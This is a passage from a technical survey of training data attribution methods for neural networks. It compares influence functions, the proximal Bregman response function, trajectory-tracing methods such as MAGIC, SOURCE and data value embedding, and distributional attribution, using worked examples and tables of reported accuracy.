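Another experiment isolates the effect of unfinished training. Starting from the trained network, Bae and colleagues ran further training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. In the worked example where training stopped at w = 1, this gives 2 − 4 = −2, which is exactly right. Compared with ordinary further training, this method raised the Pearson correlation with influence scores from 0.24 to 0.52 on Concrete, 0.44 to 0.92 on Energy, 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST. It doesn't use the PBRF's special objective, so it is independent evidence that the scores capture a real local effect.

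### Why two seeds can give different scores that are both correct

The PBRF depends on w*, so each trained network has its own. In the earlier example with solutions at w = 2 and w = −2, the scores for removing the 10 are +0.75 and −3.75. If the weight of the 10 is reduced by 1% of its share, the scores predict that the query's loss will change by +0.0075 in the first network and −0.0375 in the second. With no damping, the PBRF gives changes of +0.00754 and −0.03762. Both predictions are correct to within about half a percent, and they have opposite signs because they describe different networks.

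Someone who uses the network at w = 2 would do worse by averaging, because the average score, −1.50, has the wrong sign for their model.

Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish three measurements. Retraining measures how a training algorithm responds to the data, tracing a run measures how that run responded, and a score from the final weights measures how sensitive the finished model is to the data. People who download a model usually have only the final weights. Wei and colleagues argue that they should ask how sensitive that model is to an example, since they can't find out how much the example contributed during training.

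Vary and colleagues treat the same variation as noise in the attribution method, because their target is the average output of retrained models. Roger Grosse co-wrote both that paper and Bae and colleagues' paper. The two positions are compatible, because the difference between the scores +0.75 and −3.75 is noise to someone about to train a new network but still informative to someone who already has one.

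At least some of the variation in scores between seeds may reflect real differences between the networks. Suppose each of two networks has scores that correlate at 0.95 with its own PBRF, but the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. The two PBRFs then can't have a correlation above about 0.6, so the networks must really respond differently. Bae and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they didn't compare networks trained with different seeds.

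Some of the variation that K and Søgaard found probably comes from dividing by numbers close to zero. This variation is an artefact of the calculation, and the view that the score answers a local question gives no reason to accept it. A good test would be to compute the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) for several seeds and check whether the scores differ where the PBRFs differ.

### What a local answer leaves out

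Critics object that many users, including those cleaning a dataset to train a new model, do want to know what retraining would do. Developers of attribution methods still test them by retraining. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) removes the highest-ranked blocks of text and fine-tunes GPT-2 again with five seeds.

Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on exact retraining effects. They add that retraining an unfinished network partly measures the effect of training for longer, which isn't what people want to know. The second point is a convincing criticism of the usual tests, but it doesn't help someone who is about to train a new model. If that model ends up in a different minimum, the warm-start gap is part of what they need to predict.

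Wei and colleagues object to the PBRF because Bae and colleagues designed its objective to be close to influence functions. They prefer ordinary further training as a reference, averaged over many data orders. Influence functions did less well by this standard. Grad-Dot, which leaves out the curvature matrix, better matched the effect of a short period of further training, though its accuracy fell as training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never did as well as Grad-Dot at its best. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that gradient-based scores track a single extra training step.

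Even the size of a local effect depends on how one defines it. Wei and colleagues derived a formula for further training that also accounts for how a network that hasn't finished training would change if it continued training on all its data. In the example where training stopped at w = 1, their formula gives a shift of −1.5, while the usual score gives −2.25. The actual difference between the two further training runs is −2.

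The PBRF is much easier to predict than real training, probably because its two penalties keep the network close to its starting point. Ordinary training has no penalties to stop the exponential divergence that Schioppa and colleagues found, so a good match with the PBRF is little evidence that a score will predict the result of a long training run.

More damping makes the scores match the PBRF better, but partly by restricting how far the network can move. With very large damping, the PBRF ranking becomes the same as the Grad-Dot ranking. A high correlation therefore means little unless we know the damping, and Bae and colleagues give no rule for choosing a value for a particular use.

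Grosse and colleagues also left open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they care about, even though they evaluated their scores against it. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

### Do the scores find examples that matter?

To test usefulness, Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a small MNIST training set. They then ranked all the examples by self-influence, using both the PBRF and influence scores. With the PBRF, checking the top 20% of the list found more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence scores also did much better than random checking. This test is fairly easy, however. A mislabelled example often has a high loss, so ranking by loss might have worked too.

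Schioppa and colleagues corrected wrong predictions without retraining, a use that fits a local score better. For each error, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer for the query, and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples of the same class. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the success rate rose by only 2%. The scores had also predicted changes in loss less well for the ResNet, so in this experiment they were more useful for the model where they were more locally accurate.

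In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) used EK-FAC scores, which approximate the PBRF, for activation steering. This technique changes a language model's internal activations while it runs, usually by moving them towards the average activations for texts that express some concept. They gave more weight to texts with high influence scores. Their method outperformed existing methods of the same type at reducing toxic output, introducing a chosen object and making answers more truthful. The scores also ranked the texts very differently from methods based on activations alone. These results show that local scores can pick out useful examples, but not that those examples caused the model's behaviour, since the texts needn't come from its training data.

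Adding up scores for single examples can also mislead. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) removed random groups of training examples from three models and computed the PBRF for each group. The sum of the individual scores tended to be less accurate when the scores within a group varied more. A sum near zero, for instance, can come from large effects that cancel. They estimated the PBRF more accurately by splitting each group into clusters and accounting for the curvature that disappears with the group, but this doesn't bring the PBRF itself any closer to retraining.

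In Dai and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia sentences, one model's EK-FAC scores were enough to find influential groups. This is the best evidence that local scores can also predict retraining, but it doesn't show that any single sentence's score would hold for a model trained with a new seed.

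## The case for tracing the training run that produced the model

If someone repeats a training run with the same initial weights, data order and dropout, but leaves out one example, any change in the result must come from that example, apart from small hardware effects. The example has one definite effect on that run, so there is no variation between seeds to average away. Wang and colleagues therefore follow a single run instead of training an ensemble.

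Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this single-model attribution. Let f be the output of a model trained on a changed dataset, which varies with the seed, and let p be the predicted output. The expected squared error of the prediction is

E[(p − f)²] = (p − E[f])² + Var(f)

No attribution method can reduce the second term, because the data don't determine it, but fixing all the random choices makes it zero. In the earlier example with two solutions, the target then becomes the effect when training from the known starting point, instead of the average over both solutions.

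The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) also concerns one network, but it describes how the finished network would change if it had to stay near its present weights. Tracing a run instead estimates how the network would have turned out without training on the example. Wang and colleagues argue that people who deploy a particular model want to know the data's effect on that model rather than its average effect.

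### From one update to the end of the run

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defined this kind of influence. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic method of training on small random batches. The paper compares an SGD run with a second run that has the same initial weights and batches but leaves out one example's gradient. Wang and colleagues use the term "trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence" for the resulting change in the query's loss. They also allow the example to be left out of just one step, so a text used three times in training can get three different scores.

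Let wₜ be the weights before step t. The step uses a batch of B examples and a learning rate ηₜ:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ηₜ/B) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, wₜ)

If example z is missing from step s, the second run's weights differ from the first run's by

d = (ηₛ/B) ∇L(z, wₛ)

From then on, both runs use the same batches. As with the gap between two copies in further training, each step multiplies d by about I − ηₜHₜ, where Hₜ is the curvature matrix for that step's batch. If the run has k steps, the gap at the end is approximately

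(I − ηₖHₖ) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) (ηₛ/B) ∇L(z, wₛ)

with one curvature factor for every step after s. Multiplying by the query's gradient at the final weights gives the predicted change in its loss. If the run uses the example more than once, one adds up the contributions.

Researchers call this method unrolling. Unlike the influence formula, it doesn't require the network to have converged. It also doesn't divide by the curvature, so it avoids the near-zero denominators that probably made K and Søgaard's influence scores so unstable.

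One can score every training example at once by carrying the query's gradient backwards through the run. At each step, the dot product of the carried vector with an example's gradient gives that example's score for the step. Multiplying the vector by the step's curvature factor then prepares it for the preceding step. Hara and colleagues save the weights, batch and learning rate at every step to retrace the run, which takes far too much storage for a large network. Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024) that they knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

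### The same example, first and second

Suppose a model predicts a single number w under the loss (w − x)². It starts at w = 0 and trains on the example 10 and then the example 2, with a learning rate of 0.25. The gradient is 2(w − x), so each step moves w halfway to the example. The curvature is 2, so each later step multiplies any gap in w between two training runs by 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

If the 10 comes first, w moves from 0 to 5 and then to 3.5. The gradient of the 10 at w = 0 is −20, so removing it leaves a gap of 0.25 × (−20) = −5, which the second step halves to −2.5. If the 10 comes second, w moves from 0 to 1 and then to 5.5. The gradient of the 10 at w = 1 is −18, so removing it leaves a gap of −4.5, and no later step shrinks it.

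| Order | Final w | Final w without the 10 | Actual shift | Unrolled formula | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 2 | 3.5 | 1 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −3.25 |
| 2, then 10 | 5.5 | 1 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −2.25 |

The influence function uses only the final weights, and here it gets the comparison backwards. When the model trains on the 10 first, it ends up further from 10, so the 10 has a larger gradient at the end even though it had less effect.

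The unrolled formula is exact for w because the curvature never changes, but not for a curved query loss such as (w − 6)². When the 10 comes second, removing it raises this loss by 24.75, but the formula predicts only 4.5 because it multiplies the shift by the slope at w = 5.5, where the loss is almost flat. Holding the run fixed eliminates the noise but not the bias from assuming a small change.

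### Data value embedding

Everything in the unrolled formula except the query's gradient depends only on the training run. Wang and colleagues compute this part once for each training example and store it as a vector called the data value embedding. The example's score for any new query is then the dot product of the query's gradient and the stored vector.

During training, the method saves a compressed gradient for every example at the step that uses it. It then works backwards from the last step, replacing the curvature matrix with a Gauss-Newton approximation built from the saved gradients. An example's embedding starts as its own gradient times the learning rate. The method then subtracts a term for every later example, which is larger when the later gradient is similar. An early text about quantum computing therefore loses influence if many later texts cover the subject, but keeps it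 if few do.

Wang and colleagues measured the method's storage and speed on Pythia-410M, a language model they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The embeddings took up 171 GB, about the same as the stored vectors of LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions. The method processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, which has to recompute every gradient on the finished model.

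By these scores, data from a brief period at the start of training had a very large influence on the final model. Influence then dropped sharply and rose again gradually towards the end. No method based on the final weights could reveal this pattern. To check it, Wang and colleagues selected training batches by a separate measure of quality, but only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. This gave 96% of the improvement they got from selecting batches throughout. The result supports the general pattern over time, but it doesn't test the scores of individual examples.

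### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method of Bae, Lin and colleagues, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides the run into segments, often three, and treats the average curvature and gradients as constant within each segment. A long product of curvature factors then becomes a simple exponential. In a segment of K steps with learning rate η, a direction with curvature h keeps a fraction exp(−ηKh) of any earlier shift. An example with average gradient g in that direction adds a new shift of

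(g/n) × (1 − exp(−ηKh)) / h

A long segment of training erases most of an earlier shift in the parameters where the curvature is high and keeps most of it where the curvature is low. SOURCE can therefore account for unfinished training and for models trained on one dataset and then another. It estimates the curvature with EK-FAC. With a single segment, it nearly reduces to a damped influence function.

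SOURCE uses information about the training run, but not the exact step at which an example appeared. It estimates the example's average effect over many possible batch orders because, Bae and colleagues write, the effect on a single run may be "noisy and idiosyncratic".

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, keeps that idea and computes the derivative exactly. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and treats the whole run, including the optimizer's internal state, as one function of these weights. Differentiating the query's loss through this function shows how slightly changing each example's weight would affect that loss. MAGIC uses the actual curvature at every step, so its only approximation is extrapolating from a small change in weight to complete removal.

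To avoid storing every step, MAGIC saves a few states and recomputes the ones in between as needed. For a run of T steps, this takes about T + T log T training steps and enough memory for about log T states. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

| | Data value embedding | SOURCE | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored from the run | A compressed gradient for every example at each step that uses it | Three or six checkpoints | A few states at a time |
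| Main approximations | Small change, Gauss-Newton curvature, independent layers, SGD in place of other optimizers | Small change, constant averages within each segment, EK-FAC | Small change |
| Cost of a new query | One dot product per training example | As many times the cost of EK-FAC scoring as there are checkpoints | Three to five trainings |
| Accuracy against retraining | Spearman correlation of 0.82 for removal from the last epoch and 0.68 for removal from all ten (small convolutional network, MNIST) | LDS of 0.46 (FashionMNIST) | LDS of 0.96 (CIFAR-10) and 0.97 (Gemma-2B) |
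| Seed fixed in the test | Yes | No, averaged over several seeds | Yes |

### What the accuracy figures mean

The LDS values of 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.46 for SOURCE come from very different tests. Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data and retrained with everything else unchanged, so the reference values contained no noise from the seed. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%. The SOURCE test removed half the data and compared the scores with averages over at least five seeds. In that test, influence functions with EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.30, so SOURCE was a clear improvement for a single model.

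Fixing the seed does not by itself make scores accurate. Hara and colleagues tested their method on three datasets with 200 training examples each, repeating the same run with one example left out at a time. They compared the scores' ranking with the retraining results using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For a small neural network, tau was 0.75 on census data but only 0.45 on newsgroup posts and MNIST, where about 27% of pairs were in the wrong order. Koh and Liang's method scored lower on all three, with 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27.

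The choice of optimizer matters a great deal for data value embedding. The formula assumes SGD, but most language models train with AdamW, which adds momentum and scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Both rely on running averages that also change when an example is removed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat SGD as a workable stand-in. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this assumption affects accuracy by comparing the original formula with a version they derived for AdamW. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each formula's scores and the effect of removing an example from one step of the same run.

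| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
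| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Because the random choices are the same in both runs, seed noise can't explain the low correlations. Hardware effects and rounding still differ, but Deng and colleagues found that these contribute little. Most of the remaining error on MNIST came from the linear approximation, and this error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. For batches near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples almost perfectly at every learning rate.

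Hara and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, while Wang and colleagues made further assumptions about training and proved a bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps. Neither bound determines how large the error will be in a given network.

### Four methods on the same model

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared MAGIC and SOURCE with two methods that use only the final weights, EK-FAC and TrackStar. Bergson is an open-source library for data attribution, and TrackStar is a kind of influence function that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets. The researchers followed Ilyas and Engstrom's set-up, fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText and using 400 retrained models to test the scores for 50 queries.

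| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

All the differences in LDS are larger than the margins of error. SOURCE closes less than a fifth of the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC, which suggests that most of the benefit of tracing comes from following the run in detail.

The test also favours MAGIC, because Ilyas and Engstrom's set-up keeps the seed fixed. SOURCE estimates an average effect over many possible runs. Even a perfect estimate of that average would miss effects specific to this run, so its LDS would be below 1. The comparison shows which method best explains a particular model, but the methods might rank differently at predicting the results of training with a new seed.

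Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity-related text. They trained only a small set of added weights to save computing resources. When they removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most helpful for a biosecurity test and retrained, the loss on that test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. They treated the whole test as one query, so they needed only one trace.

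### The cost of many queries

For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the compute MAGIC needs grows with every query, while the compute for the other two stays roughly constant. Scoring all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images separately would take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. Leave-one-out retraining for all 50,000 training images would take about the same amount, since each retrained model can be tested on every query.

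An ensemble of ten models takes ten training runs plus scoring, and then works for any number of queries. Tracing with MAGIC therefore saves training compute only when there are two or three queries, or when many queries can be combined into one, as in the biosecurity test.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed per query. Differentiation is linear, so one backward trace can compute the scores for any weighted sum of queries. If many queries depend on the training data in similar ways, a few well-chosen sums are enough to estimate the scores for all of them. They propose two ways to choose the sums. MAGE is designed to reproduce the scores themselves, and SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS. With the same number of traces, each did better on its own goal than the alternatives, both on CIFAR-10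 and on a language model with 92 million parameters. This work also keeps the seed fixed.

### When the trace breaks down

Someone who has only a model's final weights can trace their own fine-tuning, but not the pretraining. Even developers who control all of training have to save the right information during the run or be able to repeat it exactly.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must have a roughly proportional effect on the result. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth and that finding a smooth variant can take work. Their high accuracy results therefore apply to smooth procedures. As a simple fix, they suggest training for a few hundred steps first and tracing only the steps after that. But this leaves out the earliest data, which had some of the largest effects in Wang and colleagues'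 experiment.

The tracing calculation can fail on long runs. *MathaMAGICal* trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then traced all 30,518 steps with MAGIC. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. After about 17,800 steps of 0.5% growth, a value that starts at 1 exceeds the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold. In total, 44.7% of the scores overflowed.

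Limiting the size of this gradient made all the scores finite but not accurate. Their LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another, neither distinguishable from chance. Each figure comes from only 12 retrained subsets, so the scores could still be moderately accurate, but the test rules out an LDS close to the 0.96 that Ilyas and Engstrom found.

Tracing worked much better over short windows of training. For a model with 152 million parameters, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in four 100-step windows, and at least 0.99 in three of them. A simple dot product of gradients at one checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same retrained models. For the smaller model, extending a window to 400 steps lowered the LDS to −0.08, though the batches were also smaller. Tracing a short window measures only how the examples in it affected a model that had already learned from all the training before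 it.

### Do the answers hold for another seed?

The same study compared scores for the same blocks of text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The Spearman correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Yet within a run, short-window scores had predicted the effects of retraining very well. If two runs both had an LDS of 0.99, and we treat LDS as a correlation with the real effects, the real effects in the two runs could correlate at about 0.4 at most. Much of the disagreement must then be a real difference between the runs, which a better calculation would not remove.

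An almost perfect trace of an old training run may therefore be almost no help in predicting which individual texts will matter in a new one. Hara and colleagues lowered test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by removing examples with harmful scores. But in their main experiment they left those examples out only in the last of 20 epochs, so the result doesn't show that the same examples would harm a network trained from a new start.

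Broader patterns were more consistent between runs in *MathaMAGICal*. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the training data, and this held across runs. In a separate test with three seeds, the researchers removed all the worked examples over eight epochs of further training. The model then solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed random blocks instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, which probably explains part of this effect.

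Ilyas and Engstrom point out that accurate traces from several seeds can be averaged to estimate expected influence. With ten seeds, this takes ten training runs to produce the models, plus the equivalent of 30 to 50 more runs for every query.

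## The case for describing a range of possible models

An example can affect every training run and still have an average effect of zero. In the earlier example with solutions at w = 2 and w = −2, suppose the output of interest is the weight w. Removing the example 10 moves w from 2 to 1.41 in half of all runs and from −2 to −1.41 in the other half. The average is 0 before and after, so the expected influence of the 10 is zero, even though the two solutions are now closer together.

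In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, which depends on the dataset. They argue that attribution should predict how removing an example changes this distribution, including its spread.

### Two examples with the same average effect

*f-INE* uses two harmful training examples to illustrate the problem. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run. Removing the second raises it by 1% in 10% of runs and has no effect in the rest. Both removals therefore raise accuracy by 0.1% on average. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, because removing the second would probably achieve nothing. Removing the second is better for someone who plans to train many models and keep the best one, since with ten runs there is a 65% chance that at least one gains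 the full 1%.

The advice to remove the second example assumes that the best run really is better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained many networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. They averaged 94.42% accuracy, and some exceeded 95%. But after long training, networks that did well on one half of the test images were hardly more likely to do well on the other half, so most of their advantage was luck with particular images. If the rare 1% gain is luck of this kind, choosing the best run brings no benefit on new data. Seed differences this large would also hide a steady gain of 0.1% from anyone who retrained only once.

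### Measuring a change in the distribution

Let X be the output of a model trained on all the data with a random seed, and Y the output of a model trained without example z. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the distributional influence of z as any chosen measure of the difference between the distributions of X and Y. They consider these measures:

- **Mean influence** is the difference between the two averages. This is the expected influence that ensembles estimate.
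- **Variance influence** is Var(Y) − Var(X), the increase in variance when the example is missing.
- **Wasserstein influence** measures how far the outcomes in one distribution must move to match the other. If both have the same number of outcomes and each outcome is a single number, one sorts the two lists, pairs them off and takes the root mean square of the gaps.

To estimate these without retraining, one trains several models on all the data and adds each model's predicted change to its own output. The new outputs serve as approximate draws from the distribution without the example. For the two solutions, this gives:

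| Output | | All data | Retrained without 10 | Predicted without 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | Outcomes | 2 and −2 | 1.41 and −1.41 | 1.63 and −1.63 |
| w | Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w | Standard deviation | 2 | 1.41 | 1.63 |
| Query loss, (w − 3)² | Outcomes | 1 and 25 | 2.51 and 19.49 | 1.75 and 21.25 |
| Query loss, (w − 3)² | Mean | 13 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Query loss, (w − 3)² | Standard deviation | 12 | 8.49 | 9.75 |

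The scores correctly predict that the spread will shrink, but they underestimate by how much. If s is the predicted change in a model's output X, the predicted change in variance is

Var(X + s) − Var(X) = 2 Cov(X, s) + Var(s)

The covariance term depends on whether models with high outputs also have high scores. An average score doesn't contain this information, so predicting the spread requires keeping each model's score together with its output.

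### Influence functions as the end point of unrolling

In unrolling, an example adds to the shift it causes in the weights whenever it appears in a batch, and curvature shrinks that shift. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that in a long enough run these two effects balance, and the shift approaches the influence function at the minimum where the run ended. The shift may also include a remainder, in directions where the loss is flat, that depends on the history of the run.

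The usual derivation of influence functions assumes a single minimum. This one allows many, but it has other conditions:

- The loss is smooth, and the weights and their shifts stay bounded.
- The learning rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the weights could still travel any distance.
- Training ends in a minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions, the shift can grow without limit.
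- In directions where the average loss is flat, the removed example has no gradient.
- In all other directions, the curvature at the minimum stays a fixed distance above zero.
- Near the minima, training with infinitesimally small steps would converge quickly enough.

Few large networks meet all of these conditions, because training usually stops early and many curvatures are close to zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore tested the result on a small regression network trained on Concrete, a dataset of concrete strengths. Late in training, the influence-function and unrolling predictions correlated at about 0.9, and smaller learning rates improved the match. The flat directions contributed almost nothing to the predicted changes in output.

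On this view, a trained model is one draw from a distribution of possible models, and its influence score estimates how that draw would shift if the example were removed from training. Adding the score to the model's output gives an approximate draw from the distribution of outputs of models trained without the example. As with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), scores vary between seeds because the shift depends on where training ended. Unlike the PBRF, distributional attribution still aims to predict the results of retraining, but it predicts their distribution and doesn't try to match individual runs.

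Keeping the seed fixed doesn't guarantee that individual runs match, because small changes in the data can send training to a different minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue for predicting distributions instead, but their own method shifts each model slightly, so it can't account for runs that switch from one solution to another. Suppose removing an example left the solutions at 2 and −2 where they are but raised the share of runs ending at −2 from 50% to 60%. The average of w would fall from 0 to −0.4, yet every influence score would be zero.

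A second proof in the paper doesn't solve this problem. It assumes the model's final weights follow a distribution that favours low losses, and lets this distribution concentrate on the best solutions. If the removed example has the same loss at all of these solutions, influence functions give the best small shift, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the change in the example's weight in the training loss. But the proof's measure of error leaves out moderate changes in how often training ends at each solution.

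### Do the predicted distributions match retraining?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 networks on the Concrete dataset, used unrolling to predict how their outputs would change without a random 10% of the data, and checked the predictions by retraining without it. The predicted outputs were closer to the retrained ones than the original outputs were, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance, so the method beat the fairly weak baseline of assuming no change.

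They also tested the effect of removing single examples by training 500 networks on all the Concrete data and 500 more without each of four examples, using independent seeds. In individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero, because the effect of one example is tiny compared with the differences between seeds. When the outputs were averaged across seeds, the correlation approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds.

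Noise clearly explains part of why influence functions did badly in earlier leave-one-out tests, but Mlodozeniec and Reid go too far when they conclude, in a poster on this work, that the cause was too few samples. The new test used exact unrolling rather than influence functions, and it covered only four removed examples. With four points, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.9 runs from about −0.45 to almost 1. Influence scores also still disagreed considerably with the results when Wei and colleagues averaged further training over 100 data orders.

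The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* uses the distributional view and averages both the influence scores and the measured effects over seeds. Because it pairs runs by seed, it should need fewer seeds than the Concrete test to detect a small effect.

### Examples that change the spread

In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that one training example had the largest effect on the average prediction and a different one had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the second example changed the average only modestly, but the trained models then disagreed much more about the test point. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find training images that affected the variance of an output but barely changed its mean, and retraining confirmed the predicted effects.

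Removing examples that increase disagreement, or adding ones that reduce it, could make a model's predictions less dependent on the seed. In related work, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group of training examples by how much more uncertain the prediction for a query becomes without them. The method estimates uncertainty from a statistical approximation of the network instead of repeated training, so the estimate may not match the spread between seeds. For single examples, the scores agree with ordinary influence scores.

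To see how much the choice of measure matters, Mlodozeniec and colleagues created 20 versions of each dataset, each missing a random 10% of the examples, and trained 50 networks on each version. They ranked the 20 removed groups by each measure of influence. The table compares the ranking by size of mean influence with the other two rankings. Displacement is the total number of places the groups must move to turn one ranking into the other, with a maximum of 200.

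| Dataset | Mean influence compared with | Overlap of top 10% | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Wasserstein influence | 47% | 27.4 |
| Concrete | Variance influence | 8% | 129.7 |
| MNIST | Wasserstein influence | 54% | 32.2 |
| MNIST | Variance influence | 11% | 106.3 |

Two random rankings would overlap by 10% on average and have a displacement of 133. On Concrete, knowing which groups change the mean is therefore almost no help in predicting which ones change the variance. Measurement noise may explain some of this mismatch. With 50 networks and roughly bell-shaped outputs, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 20%, which could easily change the order of groups with similar effects.

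The researchers also tested how well each attribution method predicted these rankings. Only unrolling captured the changes in variance. Influence functions did not, with either the exact curvature matrix or EK-FAC. The MNIST task, where influence functions succeeded, may have been easier because it involved picking out images with large effects, while the ranking test used random groups.

EK-FAC's predicted changes are also often too large or too small by a constant factor. This doesn't affect a rank correlation for the mean, but it distorts the predicted spread. Mlodozeniec and colleagues corrected the scale by comparing the approximation with exact curvature calculations on the training gradients. The correction made the predicted distributions look reasonable but improved the rankings only slightly.

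A test on larger models used five image generators trained on ArtBench, a collection of artworks. The images with the highest Wasserstein influence, mean influence and single-seed influence were all different. The choice of measure therefore affects which images rank highest, but the test doesn't show which ranking is most accurate.

### Choosing data for ten models

The most practical experiment used ten vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used EK-FAC scores to choose 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to remove. They first chose a separate set for each seed from that model's scores, and in another version they averaged the scores across models and removed the same images for all ten seeds. Both versions improved accuracy after retraining, but the shared set improved it more on average.

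They reason that if influence functions could predict the outcome for a fixed seed, choosing images separately for each seed would work at least as well. But retraining with the same seed on fewer images does not repeat the original run, because it also changes which images appear together in each batch. Ilyas and Engstrom's tests kept everything else unchanged, and their tracing method was very accurate for individual runs. The transformer result therefore points to a weakness of influence functions when training conditions change, and doesn't rule out accurate attribution for a fixed run.

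The experiment also used only mean influence, so it doesn't show any benefit from predicting the spread. It is still good evidence for averaging EK-FAC scores, which K and Søgaard's test could not provide because it used exact influence functions.

### Influence as a guessing game

*f-INE* compares distributions differently, with a method based on privacy auditing, which tests whether an observer can tell if a particular record was in a model's training data. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether to delete an example, trains a model and shows an observer a measurement such as the test loss. The more easily the observer can guess whether the example was deleted, the more influential the example is.

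The observer can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the probability of guessing that the example was missing when it was present, and β the probability of guessing that it was present when it was missing. Requiring stronger evidence before guessing that the example was missing lowers α but raises β. The lowest possible β for each α forms a trade-off curve that shows how easy the two distributions are to tell apart. For an example with no influence, the curve is β = 1 − α, the same as guessing at random.

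These curves can cross, in which case neither of two examples is more influential at every α. To rank all examples, f-INE summarises each curve with a single number, μ. This is the distance between two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, that are equally hard to tell apart:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the observer accepts a 5% false alarm rate, they notice a deletion 26% of the time when μ is 1 and 91% of the time when μ is 3. A minus sign marks influence in the opposite direction.

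A version of the central limit theorem justifies using one number. If the many small steps of training are similar enough, their combined evidence behaves like the evidence from two bell curves. But this applies to an observer who sees every step. For someone who sees only the finished model, the theorem gives an upper limit on how easy the guess can be. The formula for combining steps also adds the squares of their μ values, so if an example helps at one step and harms at another, the effects accumulate instead of cancelling.

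Using a single μ also discards some of the information that motivated the method. The two bell curves have the same width, so μ can't properly describe an example that changes the spread but not the mean.

### The f-INE algorithm

Measuring μ directly would require hundreds of trainings with and without every example. The algorithm in *f-INE* replaces them with measurements taken during training:

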